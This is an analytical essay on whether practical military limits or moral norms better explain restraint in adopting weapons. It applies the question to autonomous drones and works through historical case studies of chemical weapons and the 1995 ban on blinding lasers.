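# Will practical limits or norms slow the adoption of autonomous weapons?

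## What could hold back a weapon, and how to tell the causes apart

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have long relied on a few, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles when no sailor could react in time. The war between Russia and Ukraine has brought the technology to cheap drones. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, the weapons specialist McAuliffe (2026) reports that both sides have fielded drones that use AI to navigate, recognize targets and steer toward them. When she wrote in September, fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within the next few years.

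How quickly armed forces adopt autonomous weapons depends partly on what holds them back. They have dropped or never adopted some weapons because those weapons did not suit how they fought, were hard to supply, or revealed their users' positions. They have avoided others because officers or governments thought them wrong, or because a treaty banned them. Do practical limits or norms better predict the pace of adoption for autonomous weapons?

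The reason states gave up earlier weapons matters most to people who want limits on autonomous ones. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) lists six weapons under international bans (poison gas, biological weapons, chemical weapons, blinding lasers, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions) and credits civil society with driving the last three bans. If that is right, public pressure can lead states to give up weapons they might otherwise have kept, and a campaign against autonomous weapons has a reasonable chance of working. The military historian Bret Devereaux drew the opposite lesson from gas in *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020): "the only way you ban weapons is after they are basically useless anyway." On his view, a treaty on autonomous weapons would succeed only if the weapons turned out not to be worth having.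 Even if the campaigners are right about landmines, the same approach may not work for autonomous weapons. The political scientists Horowitz and Macdonald argued on Lawfare that activists were copying the landmine campaign although many of the factors behind its success are different for autonomous weapons.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon, and as adopting one

The definition above follows the wording of Christof Heyns, a UN investigator who reported on these weapons in 2013. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, uses it too, and notes that the Pentagon's definition includes weapons that operators can override, as long as the weapon can select and engage targets without further input. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, emphasized what a weapon can do. Her examples included missiles that select their own target after launch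 and sea mines that determine when to release a torpedo and against what. By that standard, states adopted autonomous weapons years ago, with little protest. It is still unclear whether they will adopt weapons that roam over a battlefield and pick out vehicles or people, and in discussing those weapons it is easy to confuse two kinds of software.

Terminal guidance steers a weapon through the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. Russia's Lancet drone is an example, at least as Heller describes its use. It circles a set area, then engages a preselected target with no further human intervention. Heller classifies the Lancet as having a fully autonomous mode, but says it is unclear whether anyone has used that mode, since a person normally supervises the mission.

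In autonomous target selection, software finds a target and decides to attack it without a person choosing it. On July 6, 2026, a small winged Russian drone headed for a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that AI chose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of reporting by The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the wreck held an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI models, and unencrypted object-recognition code. Ukraine is a party to the war, and a drone with only terminal guidance, which steers itself to a target a person has chosen, could carry the same hardware, so the claim depends on what the code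 shows. Counting both kinds of drone as "AI drones" overstates how far autonomous weapons have spread.

Adoption means the spread of a weapon from trials to routine use at scale. Measures of it include the number of weapons an armed force fields and their share of attacks. A Ukrainian experiment from around 2024 shows the gap between trial and adoption. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had entered a set area, lost contact with their operators, searched for targets and attacked on their own. People later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. Yet Ukraine had not brought such drones into wide use by June 2026, according to *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Syzov, 2026).

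A norm is a shared standard of what is acceptable in war, whether or not it is written into law. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* argues that autonomous weapons can set new standards of appropriate action. If so, every year of routine use would weaken the restraint that campaigners hope to rely on.

Practical limits are reasons of doctrine, logistics or detectability that make a weapon not worth using. Doctrine is an armed force's settled way of fighting, and a weapon may not fit it. Gas, for instance, leaves a residue that hinders the attacker's own advance. Logistics is the work of making, storing and moving a weapon. Most nerve agents are hard to supply because they keep for only a short time and an army would need tons of them. Detectability is how easily an enemy can find a weapon or its operator by noise, heat or radio signals. Firing a hidden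 gun, for example, reveals it. Devereaux gives these examples and brings them together under one measure, value over replacement, which is how much better a weapon does a job than the best alternative its user has. Because alternatives differ between users, an army without guided bombs may benefit from a weapon that a richer army has no reason to use.

### Three models of why limits on weapons succeed

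Several scholars have studied the history of weapon bans to find what the successful ones have in common. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, surveyed attempted bans on weapons ranging from poison and the crossbow to nuclear weapons and concluded that six traits of the weapon itself explain much of why some succeeded and others failed. The first is effectiveness, which covers both whether a weapon reaches enemies that were out of reach before and whether it can win battles or wars. Incendiary weapons, which burn defenders out of trenches and bunkers, show how much states value reach. After long campaigns over the suffering these weapons cause, states agreed to limit their use where civilians are concentrated but kept them for everything else.

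His second trait, novelty, has a mixed record. States accepted early limits on bombing from the air but resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons. Deployment, the extent to which armed forces have already built a weapon into their operations, makes a ban harder, though states will sometimes accept rules on how they use a weapon they refuse to give up. Medical compatibility is Watts's term for whether field hospitals can treat the wounds. They can treat wounds from ordinary bullets and shrapnel, but not from fragments that X-rays do not show, which states have banned. Disruptive weapons threaten those in power, who try to outlaw them and nearly always fail, as the medieval church did with the crossbow. Notoriety is public revulsion, which a patient campaign can build even against a weapon that armies use widely.

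Watts concedes that politics, religion, timing and even personalities may outweigh all six criteria. When he applied them to autonomous weapons a year later, in *Autonomous weapons* (Watts, 2016), he found signs pointing both ways but judged it unlikely that states would soon agree to specific rules with meaningful ratification. He gave particular weight to uncertainty about how effective the weapons would be. That is a slightly surprising use of the first criterion. A weapon that might turn out well is harder to ban than one armies know to be poor, presumably because states want to keep the option of using it.

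Crootof asks a narrower question, what makes an outright ban succeed, and she counts a ban as successful only if states enact it and it then limits use of the weapon. She identifies eight factors that favor success. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or if it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that its users cannot aim it at a military objective or cannot control its effects. It also helps if the weapon is ineffective, or if armed forces have other means to the same end. The ban itself should be clear and narrow, and it benefits from earlier regulation of a similar weapon. The last two factors are public concern backed by organized civil society, and sufficient commitment from states.

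She considers superfluous injury a weak predictor, since advocates of nearly every modern ban have claimed it. Most of the failed bans she studied targeted weapons that were extremely effective and could do something no other weapon could do at the time. She calls state commitment the best indicator of success, but this comes close to saying that bans work when states want them to, and it doesn't explain why states want them to. For autonomous weapons, only one factor on her list, civil society engagement, favored a successful ban. The other seven were inconclusive or suggested that a ban would fail.

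Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, reworked both lists into two dimensions, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and threats to political or strategic stability. How much a state wants a limit depends on the balance between its wish to keep the weapon and its wish to deny it to enemies. Feasibility is whether restraint can last once states want it. They have to agree on a clear limit, be able to keep to it in wartime, and have some way to verify that other states comply. An agreement also has a better chance if it requires the cooperation of fewer states. Limits are most likely to succeed when desirability and feasibility are both high.

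This second dimension covers a kind of failure that is easy to miss with Watts's list of traits, in which states sincerely want a limit but cannot keep to it once they are fighting. Scharre and Lamberth also define success more loosely than Crootof does, counting any arrangement that actually restrains behavior, including a tacit one. They find that an agreement's legal status seems to make little or no difference to whether it holds.

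All three models put military effectiveness at or near the top, but they agree less strongly than that suggests. Watts writes only that effectiveness "may be" the most important factor, and Crootof says she does not weigh her factors against one another. The claim that the two agree comes from Scharre and Lamberth. The three studies also draw on many of the same weapons, and the latest builds on the earlier ones, so their findings are not independent.

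States may also give up weapons they still find useful. Scharre and Lamberth call it "oversimplified" to suggest that no weapon with military value can be banned. If military value were all that mattered, they argue, far more states would use gas. Crootof also treats gas as an exception and tentatively adds landmines, pointing out that the United States moved toward the terms of the mine treaty in 2014 while still maintaining that the mines were militarily useful. Fear that the enemy will respond in kind is a third cause of restraint, separate from norms and practical limits. In one passage, Scharre and Lamberth write that this fear, not international disapproval, restrains armed forces in the heat of war. In another, they allow that a state's own sense of what is appropriate can also restrain them. The second version seems safer, because the first assumes that norms have no such effect,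 which is the point in dispute.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

States may leave a weapon unused because they think it is useless or because they think it is immoral, so a list of unused weapons cannot show which reason applied. A list of treaties is not much better. If states mainly ban weapons they did not want, treaties and restraint will go together even where the treaties have no effect. Watts suggests this when he writes that the bans on undetectable fragments and on chemical and biological weapons may reflect the weapons' ineffectiveness as much as the suffering they cause.

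The causes also affect each other, so in some cases there may be no single cause. Crootof observes that a clear ban makes states less likely to spend research money on related weapons. A weapon that nobody develops stays clumsy, and an observer thirty years later may conclude that armies ignored it because it was clumsy. Norms can also make a weapon less useful. Devereaux, who thinks effectiveness decides, still counts lost diplomatic standing and the distaste of one's own soldiers among the disadvantages of using gas, and both exist only because people think gas is wrong. CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* treats restraint on chemical weapons as a system that includes norms, taboos and deterrence.

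Official statements are an unreliable guide to why a weapon was held back. A government that scraps a weapon it no longer wants has good reason to call the decision humane, and an officer with moral objections may find it easier to complain about weight and cost.

### Four questions to put to each case

The useful cases are those in which the two explanations predict different things. Four questions help to find them.

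1. Was the weapon better than the alternative its user had? If not, poor value is enough to explain why it went unused, and evidence for a norm has to come from somewhere else. Some weapons work perfectly well and still fail this test. A laser that blinds permanently will disable enemy troops, but as Crootof points out, so will one that dazzles them for a while, and a state that can have the second gives up little by renouncing the first.

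2. Did someone want to use it, and did a superior refuse on moral or legal grounds? A request and a refusal in the archives are the most direct evidence of a norm at work that a historian could hope for. The grounds need close reading, because a leader who fears reprisal may still talk about law. One check is whether the same state used the weapon against enemies who could not answer in kind. An empty file proves little either way, since under a really strong norm nobody makes the request.

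3. Did restraint survive when the weapon became more useful? Here the rule stays the same while the value of breaking it goes up, which is about as close to an experiment as this subject gets. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. They renewed it in 1907, with the airplane on its way, but Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia had joined the first declaration and did not ratify the second. States were fairly willing to renounce bombing by balloon, in Crootof's summary, and far less willing once they had airplanes.

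4. Did the weapon return once the practical obstacle was gone? Suppose an army shelves a machine because it is too loud or too hard to supply, and engineers later cure the fault. If the fault was the real reason, the army should take the machine back. Devereaux commits himself to a forecast of this kind: should someone develop an agent that defeats protective suits, he expects chemical warfare to "come screaming back." Anyone who credits the taboo should expect most armies to leave the new agent alone. A return is strong evidence for practical causes. A failure to return is evidence for a norm only if the repaired weapon would now beat its rivals, which may have improved in the meantime.

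## Chemical weapons: taboo or poor value

Gas is the best example both for people who think norms restrain weapons and for people who think practical limits do. Armies used about 100,000 tons of chemical agents in the First World War. In the Second, the powers fighting in Europe built large stocks but hardly used them, and Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, found that gas had been used in only a few of the roughly 200 wars since 1918. Devereaux thinks armies dropped gas because other weapons served them better. The political scientist Richard Price attributes much of the restraint to a taboo, a norm so strong that a state marks itself as an outsider by breaking it.

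### Devereaux: a capable army has better weapons

Devereaux's argument in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* begins with how the strongest armies fight, which he calls the "modern system", a term he takes from Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) and uses slightly more broadly. By the First World War, artillery and machine guns could destroy any fixed line and stop almost any frontal attack. The armies that adapted learned to spread out, hide in the terrain and keep moving. When they attack, some units pin the enemy down with fire while others go around. Small units have to make their own decisions, because orders from above would come too late. Fighting this way takes vehicles, radios, a great deal of training, and a government that trusts its junior officers.

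Many governments can't manage all of that, so their armies dig in and fight sieges. Devereaux calls this the static system. Buying tanks is not enough for an army to move beyond it. Iraq had plenty of tanks in 1991, and by his figures it had more than 25,000 dead, compared with 292 for the coalition.

The value of gas depends on which kind of army uses it and against whom. Gas does little to a modern-system army, whose troops carry protection and seldom stay in one place. It does more to a static army, but modern-system armies already beat static ones with ordinary weapons. Gas is therefore useful mainly in wars between static armies and in attacks on civilians. Devereaux thinks these account for most uses of lethal gas since 1918.

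Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, points out that only heavy armor protects a soldier against high explosives, whereas a mask, suit, gloves and overboots give essentially complete protection against every known chemical agent. Devereaux puts the American mask at about $270 and the suit at about $200, which together cost less than the soldier's rifle.

The attacker has to spend much more than the defender. Meselson estimates that causing heavy casualties among unprotected people across one open square kilometer takes about one ton of the nerve agent sarin, or five tons of mustard gas, which blisters skin and lungs. One ton of sarin fills about 300 heavy artillery shells. Wind, temperature and terrain can change the amount needed by a factor of ten or more. Against 1,000 unprotected soldiers spread over ten square kilometers, the attacker would need ten tons of sarin and 3,000 shells. Masks and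 suits for all the soldiers cost $470,000, or about $157 for each shell. An ordinary shell of that size costs several times as much, even without the nerve agent, and the 3,000 shells would hurt few soldiers wearing protective gear.

This comparison makes the defender's position look somewhat better than it is, because the attacker can choose where to strike while the defender has to equip everyone. Equipping an army of 500,000 would cost $235 million. A rich state could easily afford that, but an army short of rifles could not.

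Armies in the First World War also used large amounts of gas for each casualty. Meselson attributes about 3% of the 15 million casualties on the Western Front, or some 450,000, to gas. If armies had used all 100,000 tons there, that would be about 220 kilograms of agent per casualty. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018) gives higher totals for the whole war: 124,000 metric tons, 66 million shells, a million casualties and 90,000 deaths. That is 66 shells per casualty and more than 700 per death. It puts Russian gas casualties alone at 425,000, a number that was so high largely because the troops lacked protective gear.

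Devereaux goes further and writes that the war's artillery casualties "very clearly" favor high explosives, ton for ton. Meselson's evidence does not support this. He concluded from German ammunition records and British casualties in 1917 and 1918 that gas and high-explosive shells caused about equal numbers of casualties. Gas failed for a different reason. It wore down men in trenches, but when troops came out to attack, defenders stopped them with machine guns and explosives. Germany was the only side with mustard gas for more than a year, and Meselson found no effect on the course of the fighting. I think this is better evidence of gas's military value than any casualty ratio.

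Gas can still slow an army that has protective gear by forcing soldiers to wear it. Meselson compares wearing the full American outfit to a rise of about 10 degrees Fahrenheit in air temperature. In hot weather soldiers have to rest more often or risk collapse, though in cool-weather exercises the gear hindered trained units little. Supporters of an American bomb called Bigeye wanted to exploit this by spraying nerve agent on cratered runways, so that repair crews would have to work in suits. Meselson objected that the attacker would be risking expensive aircraft and their crews over a defended base, while the defender could assign more repair workers.

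Mustard gas also hinders the side that uses it, because it can keep ground dangerous for hours or days, and a modern-system army expects to counterattack across that ground. Sarin disperses quickly, but it is expensive, and well-equipped opponents have protection against it.

Finally, Devereaux compares gas with weapons that states have kept. The United States, Russia, China and India have stayed out of the treaties on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, and all four have nuclear weapons. Yet the United States had destroyed about 90% of its gas by 2020 and destroyed the rest by 2023, and Russia says it has destroyed all of its own. Tucker puts the declared world total at 71,194 metric tons in *The Future of Chemical Weapons*. Devereaux infers that governments that refuse even token commitments on other "immoral" weapons must expect never to need gas.

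The comparison is useful because it holds the governments constant, but the norm still varies. States first banned gas shells in 1899, almost a century before the mine treaty, so an older and stronger norm against gas could have produced the same pattern.

### Price: the taboo had its own history

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, trace the taboo on chemical weapons to a series of accidents rather than to the weapons' uselessness. Military establishments have often judged gas favorably, they point out, and never agreed that it had no advantages. At The Hague in 1899, delegates banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed such shells, and they agreed largely because they thought the ban hardly mattered.

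After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas-warfare lobby in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets. They frightened people so much that a ban became popular. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on first use. The treaty never took effect, but negotiators reused its clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Delegates found each new ban easier to accept because it seemed only to repeat an old one.

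This history counts against Devereaux's claim that states ban weapons only after they become useless. The first ban came before the weapon, and the second went against expert advice. But neither ban required states to give up much. The Geneva Protocol let states keep making and storing gas, and many reserved the right to use it in response to a gas attack.

Price and Tannenwald also trace what governments said publicly about gas. In 1915 Germany defended chlorine as no crueler than guns and howitzers. In the 1920s the American senator David Reed argued that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq made no such claim in the 1980s, but denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, then claimed self-defense while saying it supported the general rule against gas. Price and Tannenwald take the disappearance of the humane argument as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger.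 Meselson's more mundane explanation is that nobody could call nerve agents humane, because the dose that disables a person is so close to the dose that kills.

The taboo did not protect everyone equally. The 1899 declaration bound its parties only in wars with one another, and Price and Tannenwald argue that governments came to see gas as unfit for wars between "civilized" nations. When Italy gassed Ethiopia in 1935–36, it said that Ethiopians did not deserve to be called civilized. This bias would explain why the victims of gas have mostly lived outside Europe and North America. But according to Meselson, every force attacked with gas after the First World War also lacked masks at first. Since a biased norm and the lack of a cheap defense would expose much the same people to attack, it is hard to tell from the pattern of attacks which mattered more.

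### Why leaders held back in the Second World War

Price and Tannenwald report that historians of the war broadly agree on three reasons for restraint: fear of retaliation, abhorrence backed by public opinion and law, and unprepared armed forces. The combination of reasons differed from one decision to the next.

Fear of retaliation mattered most clearly in Germany. Churchill in 1942 and Roosevelt in 1943 promised to answer gas with gas, and they had in mind massive attacks on or near cities. Legro (2000) writes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that this fear significantly influenced at least the German armed forces. Germany had nerve agents, and Tucker notes that German intelligence wrongly believed the Allies had them too. Germany also had practical reasons not to use gas: its newest agents were not ready to deliver, raw materials were short, and its conventional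 attacks had gone well. Price and Tannenwald ask why leaders should have dreaded gas more than the firebombing they already risked. Part of their answer is that earlier bans had already set gas apart as a line that a state would cross only on purpose.

Britain in 1944 is a better case for Devereaux. Churchill told his planners to consider using gas against the launching sites of the German flying bombs then hitting England. They replied that it was unlikely to do more than high explosives. Legro (1994) found in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that the chiefs of staff, led by the air force, did not want to give up explosive and incendiary bombs to make room for gas. Churchill's officers talked him out of using it, and the reasons they gave were military. But after tests in December 1939, the British had called gas "a potential weapon of great value."

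The strongest evidence that gas was rejected on moral grounds comes from the Pacific war. Price and Tannenwald write that the United States did not have to fear retaliation from Japan and that gas would have been enormously effective against soldiers in caves and tunnels. Meselson partly agrees, since he thinks gas can be far more effective than explosives against dug-in troops who lack masks. Roosevelt called such weapons "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind," according to the National WWII Museum. But the museum also gives a practical reason for not using gas, which is that the plans for it were tactically unsound.

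American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers. Legro notes that some people found this acceptable but thought it illegitimate to use gas for the same task. It is hard to see how concern for the victims could explain that, so it looks like a rule against gas in particular. But troops with flamethrowers already had a way to clear caves, which made gas less useful to them.

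Most enlisted soldiers also opposed using gas first. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyzes a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted Americans in Hawaii. Only 24% wanted to use gas first, while 67% would use it only in retaliation, even though they could have cited Japan's earlier use of gas in China as a justification. Those who had experienced tear gas in training were less willing to use chemical weapons. Some of the 67% may have been worried about reprisals rather than morally opposed. The Pacific case is good evidence for a norm, but it does not include a documented request to use gas that was refused on moral grounds alone.

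### How stigma can make a weapon impractical

Price and Tannenwald argue that the third reason, the practical problem of unpreparedness, was partly a product of the norm, because legal and moral opposition had kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon. Legro describes this neglect within the armed forces but attributes it more to military culture than to morality.

British army officers remembered gas from the First World War with distaste. It had brought civilian chemists into their work and given special privileges to the companies that handled it. Between the wars the army left gas to its director of artillery and spent little on it. The air force was better suited to delivering gas but did not control its development, and it was willing to go without gas when paying for it might reduce spending on bombs. In 1942 the air commander Hugh Dowding drafted an article that called for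 dropping mustard gas on Germany, and the chiefs of staff made him delete the line. German officers objected that gas shells would clog supply lines and that gas attacks needed central control in an army that prized initiative.

This kind of neglect reinforces itself. Few ambitious officers will build a career on a weapon their superiors dislike. Without advocates, the weapon gets little money, so few crews are trained and there is little chance to work out good tactics. When a prime minister finally asks about gas, his planners have to compare a bombing force with years of practice to a gas force that nobody has built up. They can honestly answer that explosives are better, even if stigma is part of the reason.

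Officers who dislike a weapon also don't look for excuses to use it. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo killed several Germans with mustard gas. The German foreign ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, but General Halder blocked the plan. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. The gas killed soldiers and, by Legro's figure, some 1,000 civilians, yet the Allies tried to keep the incident secret. By contrast, submarine and bombing incidents in the same war led to escalation.

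It is uncertain how much of this was due to stigma. Officers who were irritated with chemists and worried about supply lines might have made the same complaints about any awkward new weapon. Neglect cannot explain the whole record either. Armies were desperate to make gas work in the First World War, the United States and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tons in the Cold War, and chemists have screened hundreds of thousands of substances since 1915. Even so, influential studies for the US Army in the 1960s concluded that gas was generally much less effective than conventional weapons against trained troops with modern protection. Stigma may help explain why Britain was unready in 1944, but it does not explain why gas did so poorly against masks when armies put real effort into it.

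### Iraq, Syria and wars against insurgents

Iraq turned to gas in 1983, when Iran's massed infantry attacks were overwhelming its positions. Iran's Basij militia had no gas masks, and its Revolutionary Guards would not shave their beards, so their masks leaked. Devereaux expects gas in this sort of war, where a poorly performing army attacks one that cannot protect itself. Meselson doubts that gas achieved much even here. It caused a very small fraction of Iran's casualties, and he credits Iraq's survival mainly to its advantage in armor, artillery, aircraft and supplies.

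The view that chemical weapons are poor value explains Iraq's choice of targets better than its escalation. Tucker writes that Saddam Hussein became bolder when his first attacks brought no international condemnation, and introduced nerve agents in March 1984. Four years later his air force killed an estimated 5,000 civilians in the Kurdish town of Halabja. If Tucker is right, outside reactions could have restrained even a desperate government that had found a weapon it wanted.

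Syria's government also used gas out of weakness. Its air force was dropping barrels of explosives and scrap metal, so gas only had to be more useful than these crude bombs. Sarin killed more than 1,000 people, mostly civilians, in a Damascus suburb in August 2013. Under threat of American strikes, Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping and using such weapons, and gave up the stocks it declared.

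Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack in Syria had reinforced the norm. He held that a norm can survive a violation, and that the test is how violators justify themselves and how others respond. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, and the outcry was far greater than over Iraq. This is a reasonable test of whether a norm still exists but a poor test of whether it restrains anyone, because a government can deny an attack and then carry out another, as Syria did. A sarin attack in 2017 killed 83 people, and Carnegie Council cites estimates of at least 50 chemical attacks over the war.

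In *Long Ignored*, Cross (2017), a former American intelligence analyst, argues that writers on both sides have overlooked how useful poisons are against insurgents. In the 1970s, the white-minority government of Rhodesia poisoned guerrillas with biological agents and toxic farm and industrial chemicals. If his Rhodesian sources are credible, the poisons sometimes killed or injured more guerrillas than the army's conventional operations did. Soldiers struggled to find the guerrillas, but poison could reach them in their camps and villages. Cross found no evidence that officials even discussed how other countries would react. Rhodesia was already under sanctions and had little to lose.

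In Syria too, American officials judged in 2017 that the government had used gas to make up for a shortage of troops. Cross concludes that norms have little influence when a regime is fighting for survival, and that only a credible threat of force prevents chemical attacks. His own evidence does not fully support this, since he reports that Syrian gas attacks apparently continued after an American missile strike in April 2017.

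Cross's cases also show a gap in Devereaux's argument that capable armies don't need gas against weak opponents because they can already crush them. In a guerrilla war the difficulty is usually finding the enemy, and firepower does not solve that. France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam could have used lethal gas on guerrillas without fearing gas in return, and Price and Tannenwald count both as cases that deterrence cannot explain. Devereaux could reply that gas would have killed the villagers whom those armies hoped to win over. The two wars are some evidence for the norm, but they are not conclusive without records of officers requesting lethal gas.

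### Russian use of irritants in Ukraine

Russia has one of the world's largest armies, and there is considerable evidence that it has used gas as a routine weapon in Ukraine. In 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, confirmed the use of CS, a tear gas, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Police may use CS against rioters, but the convention bans it in combat. In November 2026 Ukraine published an OPCW-supported investigation of an attack near the village of Illinka on September 20, 2024. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) reports that investigators linked Russian forces to a CS grenade dropped by a drone.

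The OPCW's staff found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met their standards, but that finding does not assign blame to Russia. Russia's envoy said the investigation relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). The Ukrainian news site h.ua reported that Ukrainian investigators suspect a Russian colonel of ordering the attacks and count at least seven CS grenades used on one border unit's positions in about four months. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 such cases during the war, according to the news agency UNN. That count comes from a party to the war, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than a few undisciplined soldiers could account for.

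A graver accusation involves chloropicrin, a more toxic choking agent used in the First World War. The US State Department said in May 2024 that Russia had used it against Ukrainian troops, and Dutch and German intelligence services said the same in July 2025. Russia accuses Ukraine of using it twice in 2026, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.

Devereaux limits his argument to lethal agents, so tear gas does not strictly contradict it, but his reasoning ought to apply there too. If masks are cheap and explosives do more damage, a capable army should not bother with tear gas either. Meselson's account of Vietnam suggests that an army might still use it because gas makes conventional weapons more effective against troops without masks. American forces there used CS together with such weapons, since soldiers who flee a gas-filled dugout are easier to hit. Value over replacement compares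 a ton of gas with a ton of explosives, so it does not account for the benefit of using them together.

Drones probably help as well. Meselson's estimate of a ton of sarin per square kilometer assumes the attacker has to cover a whole area, but a drone pilot can see a dugout and drop one grenade into it.

Devereaux's defenders could say that Russia is fighting a static war with a static army, and so belongs with Iraq and Syria. They may be right, but they would need to classify the army by its training and tactics before considering whether it uses gas. Otherwise, any army that uses gas could be called static, and no case could count against the theory. A reader of Devereaux's essay instead asked why neither side was using gas in a war that had become so static. An unsigned reply said that both armies still fought in the modern way and that gas would change little.

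Russia does not appear to have used nerve agents on the battlefield, although British authorities blame it for using one in an attempted assassination in England in 2018. Fear of retaliation in kind is an unlikely reason, since Ukraine declared no chemical stocks under the convention. The protection that masks give could be the reason, as could the greater stigma of nerve agents or the risk of a stronger Western response. Russia still shows the norm some respect in public by denying Ukraine's charges and accusing Ukraine of the same offense, whereas Germany openly defended its use of gas in 1915. By Price's test the taboo is alive, but in late November 2026, two years after the OPCW first confirmed the use of CS, 34 countries and the European Union were still calling on Russia to stop.

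## Blinding lasers: banned before use

A laser too weak to burn skin can still destroy an eye, because the eye focuses the beam on the retina. In October 1995 the members of the CCW, the UN convention on especially cruel or indiscriminate conventional weapons, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Blinding lasers had almost no combat record for either side of the argument to draw on, whereas gas had a long one. British warships carried a blinding laser in the early 1980s, and *Optical warfare* (Haystead, 1997) reports that it may have contributed to the loss of three Argentine aircraft in the Falklands War. The paper also repeats claims that Soviet, Vietnamese and Iraqi forces blinded enemies with lasers, but no documents support them.

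### The campaign and the American reversal

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Arkin in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Doswald-Beck worked on the ban as a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), she recalls that when Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

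Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of experts on blinding lasers. At one, the experts compared blindness with other war injuries, because states that opposed a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. Many officials also doubted that the law should limit what an army could do to enemy soldiers in combat, though they agreed that it should protect civilians. In 1994 the Red Cross condensed its case into an eight-page brochure. Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which gave blinding lasers some of the stigma attached to gas. The World Medical Association and an association of blinded veterans joined the campaign.

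Doswald-Beck thinks that two weapons close to mass production then ended governments' indifference. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, promising in a leaflet that it could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The other weapon was the American Laser Countermeasures System (LCMS), which clipped onto an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to disable gun sights and other optics, but the US Army said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet. In May Human Rights Watch (1995) publicly identified ten American laser weapon programs and said all of them appeared capable of blinding people.

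The CCW's members called their 1995 conference in Vienna mainly to tighten the rules on landmines. They decided by consensus, so a single opponent could have blocked a protocol on lasers. In January the United States was the only delegation to oppose any such protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. In July, 51 members of Congress urged Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding. On August 31 the Army awarded a production contract for the LCMS, and the next day Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and endorsed negotiations. China, which had said little until then, announced at the first working session that it was ready to negotiate. States adopted Protocol IV on October 13.

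### What the protocol forbids and what it allows

Protocol IV forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, whether blinding is their only combat function or one of several. It covers the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. Parties may not transfer such weapons to anyone. Blindness counts as permanent if it is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling, which the text equates with vision worse than 20/200. (Someone with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what other people see at 200.)

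The text does not forbid making or storing the weapons. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate.

Dazzlers, which blind a person only briefly, remain legal, as do rangefinders, target designators and lasers that disable cameras and other sensors. Blinding someone incidentally with one of these does not break the ban, but states must take "all feasible precautions", including training, to prevent it. Lasers that burn people to death are also legal, an anomaly that Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* describes as hard to justify.

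A soldier looking through binoculars is a harder case, because the laser blinds the soldier without damaging the binoculars. Arkin took the text to permit this, since it protects only unenhanced vision and exempts lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argued that the exemption covers only incidental blinding, and that blinding someone through binoculars is deliberate.

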